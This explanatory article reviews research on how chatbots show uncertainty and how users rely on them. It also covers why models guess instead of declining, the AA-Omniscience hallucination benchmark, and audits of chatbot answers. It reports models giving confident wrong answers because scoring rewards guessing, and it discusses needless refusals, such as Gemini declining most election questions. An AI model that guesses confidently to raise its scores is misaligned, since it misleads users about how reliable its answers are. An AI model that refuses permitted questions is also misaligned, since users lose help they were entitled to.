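Even a hedge that matches the AI's reliability is useful only if it changes what the reader does. The major chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also commonly link to sources (Warren, Eser and colleagues, *When Should I Trust This?*, 2026), and some replies contain hedges. The confidence labels, percentages and highlights in the experiments below come from mock-ups and research prototypes.

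A general warning appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help a user decide which answers to check. It may still make people more careful overall. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which written disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust.

### Trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

A display of uncertainty can lower people's trust in a chatbot without helping them use it better. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a user decides which answers to accept.

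| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 of 70 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 points |
| General warning | 49 of 70 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 points |
| Marks on likely errors | 63 of 70 (90%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 50 points |

In this example, the warning lowers trust, and the user rejects 14 more correct answers to avoid six more errors. The marks improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Better reliance does not guarantee more accurate final answers, because a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

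### What "85%" means to users

In March 2025 Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who regularly used AI. The interviewees looked at mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects. In one version, "85%" appeared under one reply and "30%" under another. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to "high" or "low". But they disagreed about what confidence meant:

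- the chance that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. These meanings lead to different expectations. If a reply makes 20 claims, a reader who takes 85% as the share of accurate claims expects three errors, while one who takes it as the chance that the whole reply is correct expects that there are probably none. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who reads the score as "already verified" will probably check too little. They suggest explaining what the score measures and what it is based on, as researchers recommended for the "30%" in rain forecasts.

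The interviewees thought that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, and that high confidence in a wrong answer would be much more serious. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. The share who thought it was important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence ranged from 79% for health advice to 42% for role-play and games. But asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources provided. Fourteen said they always checked answers, and 39 said they never did.

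### An experiment with one screenshot each

For the main experiment, in June 2025, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 US adults. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating a block's acceleration or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The reply was either correct or wrong. The wrong plant advice, for example, was to water it every day. The researchers combined these versions with six displays:

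- no indicator
- a small label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus wording such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

Participants rated the reply's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the reply was correct and rated their trust again.

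Among people who saw some sign of confidence, high-confidence replies got an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and low-confidence replies got 3.62. Correct and incorrect replies also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. People therefore rated incorrect replies fairly high, and a sign of low confidence did little to lower those ratings.

The type of display mattered even less, explaining under 0.5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Initial trust was highest with the small labels, followed by source icons, and lowest with percentages, which most interviewees had preferred. The gaps were only about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The displays also seemed to have less effect on the medical question, although health was the topic on which survey respondents most wanted to know about low confidence.

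Once participants learned whether the reply was correct, the differences between displays disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a correct reply and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell more when a high-confidence reply proved wrong, but the interaction behind this result explained only about 0.1% of the variation. Averaged over correct and wrong replies, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Part of that difference may reflect higher initial trust in the high-confidence replies.

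The angry interviewees were imagining a chatbot they depended on, whereas participants in the experiment judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make. The participants couldn't learn whether "high confidence" was a reliable sign, and repeated errors might have damaged their trust far more. The experiment also can't show whether the displays improved appropriate reliance, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence to replies regardless of whether they were correct.

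### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

The wording of a hedge may affect how people respond to it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, which were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot and were wrong for four of the eight questions. Two groups saw hedges in half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). All participants could search the web.

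| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference in the table was in willingness to use the system, so the evidence for using "I" is weaker than it may seem.

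Accuracy must have improved because people got better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers in particular. The AI was right on exactly half the questions, so general distrust that led people to reject right and wrong answers equally often would have left their accuracy unchanged. An exploratory analysis in the paper supports this explanation.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. But they were about equally accurate on both, at 76% and 74%, so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

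These results come from an AI that was wrong half the time, and people without it did at least as well as those who saw hedges. With a more accurate AI, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers. The questions also had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the wrong one gave the right one. With an open-ended question, such as what year a bridge opened, someone who doubts a chatbot's answer still has to look up the correct one.

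Links to sources make checking easier, but participants clicked a link for about a third of the answers, while saying they had relied on the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some had apparently read only the titles. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers, and checking those sources helped them judge when to rely on the AI. Several of Warren's interviewees wanted the relevant passage quoted beside the claim, which would let users see whether the source supports it without clicking.

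### Hedges in the right and wrong places

A chatbot's hedges would guide users much better if they appeared only when it was wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game. A human "Helper" could see a target pattern and described each piece to an AI "Worker", which chose from 24 similar pieces. An instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece" could easily fit more than one of them.

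The researchers showed 210 people the recordings from the Helper's side and asked whether they would accept each move or do something else, such as undo it or ask for an explanation. About 36% of the moves were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
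| Message plus description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a precise description cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, because participants could compare the chosen piece with the instruction. Adding hedges to the description lowered it further, to 36%. For the wrong moves that received a hedge, acceptance was 34%, compared with 59% when the same moves had only a description.

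The researchers could place those hedges because they knew which moves were wrong. A real product would have to estimate which moves are wrong, so they also tried a version based on the AI's own uncertainty. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge when the entropy of its answer exceeded 1.34 nats, which is about the entropy of a choice among four equally likely pieces.

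This rule put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, a precision of 69%. Hedges placed at random would have been nearly as precise, because 64% of all the moves were wrong.

| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the AI's own hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Correct, with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Correct, without a hedge | 69% | 72% |

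The main drawback was that acceptance of correct moves with a hedge fell by 37 points, although Poelitz and colleagues report this only as a description of the data. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, which was not statistically significant but could mean that people take the absence of a hedge as reassurance. But when only wrong moves had hedges, people also accepted fewer of the wrong moves without one, 37% instead of 51%.

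Further tests help explain why the AI's own hedging missed so many errors. Vaguer instructions led the models to make more mistakes and report more uncertainty. Adding lookalike pieces also raised the error rate, from 19% to 50% in one comparison, but barely changed the reported uncertainty. The model often moved its confidence from the right piece to a lookalike instead of dividing it between them. A hedge based on that uncertainty would warn users about a vague instruction but often fail to warn them that the AI had confused two similar pieces.

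### Scores for whole answers and marks on single claims

A long reply can contain twenty correct claims and one serious error, but a single score for the whole reply would not show where the error is. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty with a version that showed none. They gave eight medical questions to 192 people with chatbot experience, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw a single score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

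None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% with a single score to 66% with no display. They did change how people worked:

- **Highlighted words:** People agreed with the AI 73% of the time, up from 67% without a display.
- **Scores for each argument:** People clicked links on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw no display.
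- **Single score:** People became slightly less confident in their own answers, with no significant change in agreement or checking.

More detail could therefore make people check less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the scored arguments in place of outside evidence. One participant felt no need to verify because the tool had already summarised "all key information". But the same model wrote the answer and scored the arguments, so reading the scores was not an independent check.

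The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail. The word highlights used token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model for a percentage, and the displays also looked very different from one another. The researchers argue that these differences reflect how such tools work in practice. They also deliberately kept the model's poorly calibrated scores, and better-calibrated scores could have produced different results.

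Other studies have had mixed results with highlighting. Warren and colleagues describe two from 2025. In one, by Do and colleagues, highlighting phrases according to how factual they were made answers easier to check and increased trust. In the other, by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but also made people reject more correct ones. The higher trust in the first study isn't necessarily an improvement, and the rejected correct answers in the second resemble the false alarms in the puzzle experiment.

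The choice of what to highlight also matters. Warren and colleagues cite a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers finished tasks faster when a tool highlighted the code they were likely to edit. Programmers can act on those highlights, whereas a word highlighted in red in a medical answer may be uncertain only because another word would have fitted equally well.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that tries to make marks easier to act on. The prototype marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, and relations between claims, such as conflicting dates. It then ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check. In a test, 18 people each reviewed two long replies, one with U-Lens and the other with a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. They could make up to five checks on each reply.

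People finished in an average of 22 minutes with U-Lens, compared with 29 with the sentence labels. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged the claims they checked correctly 72.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Both displays used the same kind of confidence estimate, so much of the benefit probably came from ranking, explanations and more precise marks. The test didn't include a single score for the whole reply, so it can't show that marks on individual claims work better than a single score.

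Even helpful marks have drawbacks. Six of the 18 participants in the U-Lens study worried that jumping between marked passages fragmented their understanding of the reply or made them overlook the rest. One said there was "no way" they would check an error in a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. Eight found that the explanations contained too much information or were repetitive. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, some people used the highlighted words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

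These complaints suggest a practical limit on how many marks a reply should have. Too many make the reply hard to read and waste the user's time, but if there are only a few, the user may assume that everything unmarked is reliable. A quoted source beside each important claim would also help users catch unmarked errors, provided they read the quotes.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

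An AI answer can also change how users judge their own uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

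In one experiment with 310 people, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. In an earlier version with a live AI, the rates were 36% and 6%, but the AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The second version used saved answers to rule out such failures as the cause of the difference.

People with AI access answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the experiments without financial incentives, they answered correctly 9% of the time, versus 27% for people without AI. The AI's advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right, as well as leading them to answer questions they would have skipped. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

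Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In an experiment with 843 people, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Someone trying to earn as much as possible should answer only when more than 50% sure.

| With payment for accuracy | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
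| No AI | 41% | 27% | 32% | Lose about 3 cents |
| AI available | 8% | 16% | 76% | Lose about 36 cents |

People with AI who were not paid for accuracy declined to answer only 2% of questions and got 11% right. Those who were paid asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI access to weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no significant evidence that it did.

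The effect also occurred when people did not choose to consult the AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with payment.

The researchers didn't vary how confident the advice sounded, so we don't know whether a hedge would have made people more willing to decline to answer. The first-person hedges in the medical experiment suggest that it might, but those participants could search the web for evidence and had to choose yes or no. Newer models also did better on the film questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the question about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the others. When advice is usually right, it would often be sensible to follow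 it instead of answering "I don't know", and these experiments can't show how well people would notice when it was wrong.

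## When chatbots answer and when they decline

The AI model misled people on the film questions in the previous section partly because it answered them at all. If it had replied "I don't know", participants would have had no wrong advice to copy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that chatbots guess because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In one example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

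### Where wrong answers come from

A language model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if everything in the text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting an equal mix of true statements and random false ones into true and false. When there are many possible wrong answers, the share of a model's written statements that are false is at least about twice the share of the mix it would sort wrongly. A model that could not tell true from false would sort half of the mix wrongly, so nearly everything it wrote would be false.

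Birthdays are especially hard for a model because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This result doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot, because the proof applies to models whose probabilities roughly match the training text, and later training can change how closely they match. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never make anything up if it said "I don't know" to everything else.

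### Why guessing pays

Later training is supposed to turn a model that imitates text into a reliable assistant, but developers judge their progress mostly with tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and a blank scores 0. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, as with a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

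Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Web search reduces errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

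The reward models that score answers during training can add to the problem because they tend to give confident answers higher scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a plausible but made-up answer may therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know".

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for answering is

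p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds t should therefore set

k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

The chatbot from the first section, for example, was correct on 48 of the 60 answers it marked as 90% confident and on 24 of the 40 it marked as 60% confident.

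| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers only the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 44 | 36 |
| 3 | 75% | −12 | 12 |
| 9 | 90% | −180 | −60 |

With a penalty of 3, the chatbot does better by declining the 40 doubtful questions, although a user who can easily check an answer might prefer to see all the answers.

The chatbot is also overconfident, so it needs better calibration before it can respond sensibly to the penalty. At t = 0.85, the penalty is about 5.7. The chatbot would still give its "90%" answers, but only 80% of them are correct, so it would lose 20 points.

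### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that a few new tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many existing ones that reward guessing. They want penalties in the tests that companies already compete on, including SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing faults in software.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that may fail are useful in work such as coding. This seems right when something else will catch the failure. A software project's tests can reject a bad fix with little effort, but a chat window has no such check for an invented date.

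Any choice of the threshold t is also somewhat arbitrary. A wrong drug dose can do much more harm than a wrong opening year for a bridge. Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect its likely harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies too much between uses. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the instructions state it, because the model can adjust to it. An auditor could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model declines more often and makes fewer errors as t rises.

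They also concede that "correct", "wrong" and "don't know" are crude categories. A long biography counts as "wrong" whether it has one wrong date or is wrong throughout. A chatbot can also express doubt without saying "don't know", for example by leaving out a detail or asking a question.

Another weakness is that the argument rests on a proof about the best strategy and a survey of tests. These show that guessing raises scores, but not how much of chatbots' guessing comes from developers pursuing those scores. An experiment that trained the same model under both kinds of grading would be better evidence.

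### The AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis built a test that penalises guessing, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer without web search or other tools. They are told to answer only if confident and that no answer is better than a wrong one.

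Another AI model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. The grader counts "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as wrong and "I'm not certain of the exact value" as not attempted. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and the other two outcomes score 0:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

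The penalty of 1 corresponds to t = 0.5, but the instructions don't include this threshold. A model that takes "only if confident" to mean 90% will decline many questions where answering would have raised its score.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions that the model got right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none, not the share of all answers that were wrong.

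In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### The most accurate model seldom declines

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it 79% accuracy and an index of 67 at its highest effort setting. The other figures follow from these two:

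- **Wrong answers:** 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions
- **Declined or partially correct:** 100 − 79 − 12 = 9%
- **Hallucination rate:** 12 / (12 + 9) ≈ 57%

The true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%, because the published figures are rounded. Even at the low end, Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer more often than not when it doesn't know the right one. Of the questions it answers either correctly or wrongly, it gets 79 out of 91 right, or 87%. A user who heard only "57% hallucination rate" would badly underestimate how often its answers are right.

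Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, at 4%. Neither is among the top three on the index, where third place scored 64, so with that hallucination rate neither can have answered more than about 66% of questions correctly. They answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, but almost never gave a wrong answer when they lacked the right one.

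Which model is better depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% right and 2% wrong, and declines the rest. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 wins by 67 to 58. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model wins by 54 to 43. (Fable 5.2 might decline more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.)

Artificial Analysis reports in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that, on the older version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. A model can therefore decline more often without getting fewer answers right, at least when it also knows more than its predecessor. In Artificial Analysis' September ranking, Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Astra ranked higher because it gave fewer wrong answers, even though Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy.

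Figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) for two earlier Fable models show how results change when a model becomes more willing to answer. The share of wrong answers and the index are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model, older version of test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43 |

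Fable 5.1's share of correct answers rose by 1.8 points, and so did its share of wrong ones. On balance, its extra answers were right half the time, and with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, guessing at that rate neither raises nor lowers the score. An ordinary accuracy test would count only the improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a similar change for Claude Opus 5, whose accuracy was 7 points higher than its predecessor's and whose hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

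Results from 2025 also suggest that how often a model guesses depends on more than public tests. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5, although their developers faced the same leaderboards. Haiku also answered fewer questions correctly, at 16% compared with 39% for GPT-5.

### Limits of the test

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the September ranking, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Its index would also be zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

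The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it currently declines. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, and its wrong answers would stay at 12% of all questions. But the share of questions it didn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by that share, would rise from 57% to 60%. In the company's overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, the model would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, a net loss of 0.04. The AA-Omniscience index doesn't have this fault and would rise by 1.

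The grader marks a reply "not attempted" only when it gives no answer. If 1931 is incorrect, "possibly 1931, but please check" would count as wrong, just like "definitely 1931". The test therefore measures whether models decline to answer, but not whether their wording warns the user.

The results also do not show how often a chatbot with web search misleads people, because the questions are deliberately hard and a search could answer many of them. When its safety filters flag a request, Anthropic's service sends the request to another Claude model, so some scores describe a combination of models. This happened on 9% of the questions when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.

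Models don't seem to have gained much from memorising the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Companies' own figures and rules

AI companies publish their own hallucination rates, often calculated with different denominators. When OpenAI released the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it also published SimpleQA results for two of its models. SimpleQA is the set of difficult factual questions used in the hedging tests described earlier.

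| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

By accuracy alone, the older o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, instead checked individual claims in replies to typical ChatGPT requests, with web browsing on. About 4.5% of claims by the GPT-5 reasoning model were wrong, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor o3. The 4.5% is consistent with AA-Omniscience's 81% for GPT-5 because the first is a share of all claims on everyday subjects, while the second is a share of only the hard questions that the model failed to answer correctly without search.

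OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranked five outcomes from best to worst in its 2025 editions: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. AA-Omniscience doesn't score hedged answers differently from confident ones, so it can't show whether a model follows the full ranking. The ranking also doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, and the choice between giving a doubtful answer and giving none depends on those differences.

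Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says it should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This rule is close to the faithful wording discussed earlier. A Claude model could follow it by hedging its guesses and still have a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, so the index alone can't distinguish that model from one that ignores the rule.

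### Training models to decline

Developers can build the same incentives into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model learns to guess, for the same reason as on a test. *TruthRL*, a 2025 paper, used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

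Another approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in which Damani and colleagues asked a model to give a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the squared error used in the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 or 0, as before. The model again does best by stating the true chance p that its answer is right, and its average reward is then p². That rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first y, it could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the method cut expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy.

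A model trained with fixed rewards for declining applies the same threshold to every user. With a penalty of 1, a well-calibrated model would withhold an answer it rated 45% likely to be right, even from a user who only wanted a lead to look up. If a model gives a reliable confidence instead, developers can set a high threshold for drug doses and a low one for pub quizzes, or show the doubtful answer with a warning. The number of needless refusals then depends on the threshold and on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

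## Public audits of chatbots as users see them

AA-Omniscience tests models without web search. ChatGPT and Gemini are products built around models, and a product can be more or less reliable than its model alone. Fact-checkers, broadcasters and consumer groups have therefore begun to audit chatbots' answers to the public. They have found many errors, but most of their audits measure accuracy and provide little information about how confident the wrong answers sounded.

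### How a product differs from its model

A chatbot app can give different answers from the same model reached through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions straight to the model. The app adds web search, hidden instructions from the company and the user's settings, and each can change the answer. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes a test of three chatbots with 100 questions about the 2024 UK election. Gemini declined 90 of them, probably because Google had restricted its answers about elections, so the refusals don't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

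The user's location matters too. Which?, a UK consumer group, found that chatbots tended to give US-centred answers unless the question mentioned the UK. Companies can also change the model behind an app without telling users, so an audit result may be out of date within weeks.

Even two products from the same company can perform differently. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, reports a September 2025 Which? test of six AI tools on 40 common questions. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did better than Gemini on legal and health questions but worse on money and consumer rights. An overview appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while AI summaries in search results did worse.

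A trial by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact led to a dispute over the difference between AI models and the products people use. From February 2026, its reporters took claims they were about to write about and asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each. They counted 39 major errors in five months. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API, which is not how most people use ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them.

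Google's retest doesn't settle the matter, because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when a search could find the charity's articles. Several models in the trial had corrected themselves by finding those articles. To know what users saw on a given day, auditors have to save the app's answers that day.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks in which the charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, the benchmark covered five models.

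The markers used five criteria:

- **Factuality:** Are the claims accurate, and do they represent the evidence correctly?
- **Transparency:** Does the chatbot communicate uncertainty, cite good sources, admit its limitations and separate fact from opinion?
- **Timeliness:** Is the information current, and does the chatbot recognise when its knowledge may be stale?
- **Consistency:** Does it give materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings?
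- **Civic responsibility:** Are answers on democratic questions balanced and free of misinformation?

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. People who ask what they are entitled to can lose money or rights because of such errors. A date beside each figure would let users check whether the rule had changed since.

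Several models also gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This is an example of what the first section calls missing input, since the user hasn't said where they live. England has about 85% of the UK's population, so an answer that gives only the English rule can be right for most people who ask but wrong for nearly everyone in Scotland. The chatbot could ask where the user lives or list the rule for each nation, and either would be better than adding "probably". Laughlin reports that the tools Which? tested often made the same mistake, particularly on legal questions.

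Full Fact also found that the models varied in how explicitly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Inconsistency is hard for users to notice because they normally ask once, and a chatbot that sounds equally certain from one day to the next gives them no hint that its answer might change.

### What other audits measured

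Error rates from different audits are not comparable because the questions differ. In a narrow test described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Two paid versions got more answers right than their free equivalents but also more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

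The Tow Center also looked for signs of doubt, such as "might" or "I couldn't locate the exact article". ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, never declined to answer and signalled doubt in only 15 replies. Even if all 15 were wrong, 119 of the 134 misidentifications (89%) came without a warning. CJR's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content* reported an earlier test in which ChatGPT expressed doubt in seven replies and gave 153 answers that were partly or entirely wrong. ChatGPT hedged too seldom in both tests, but judging whether it hedged in the right places would also require the number of hedges on correct answers.

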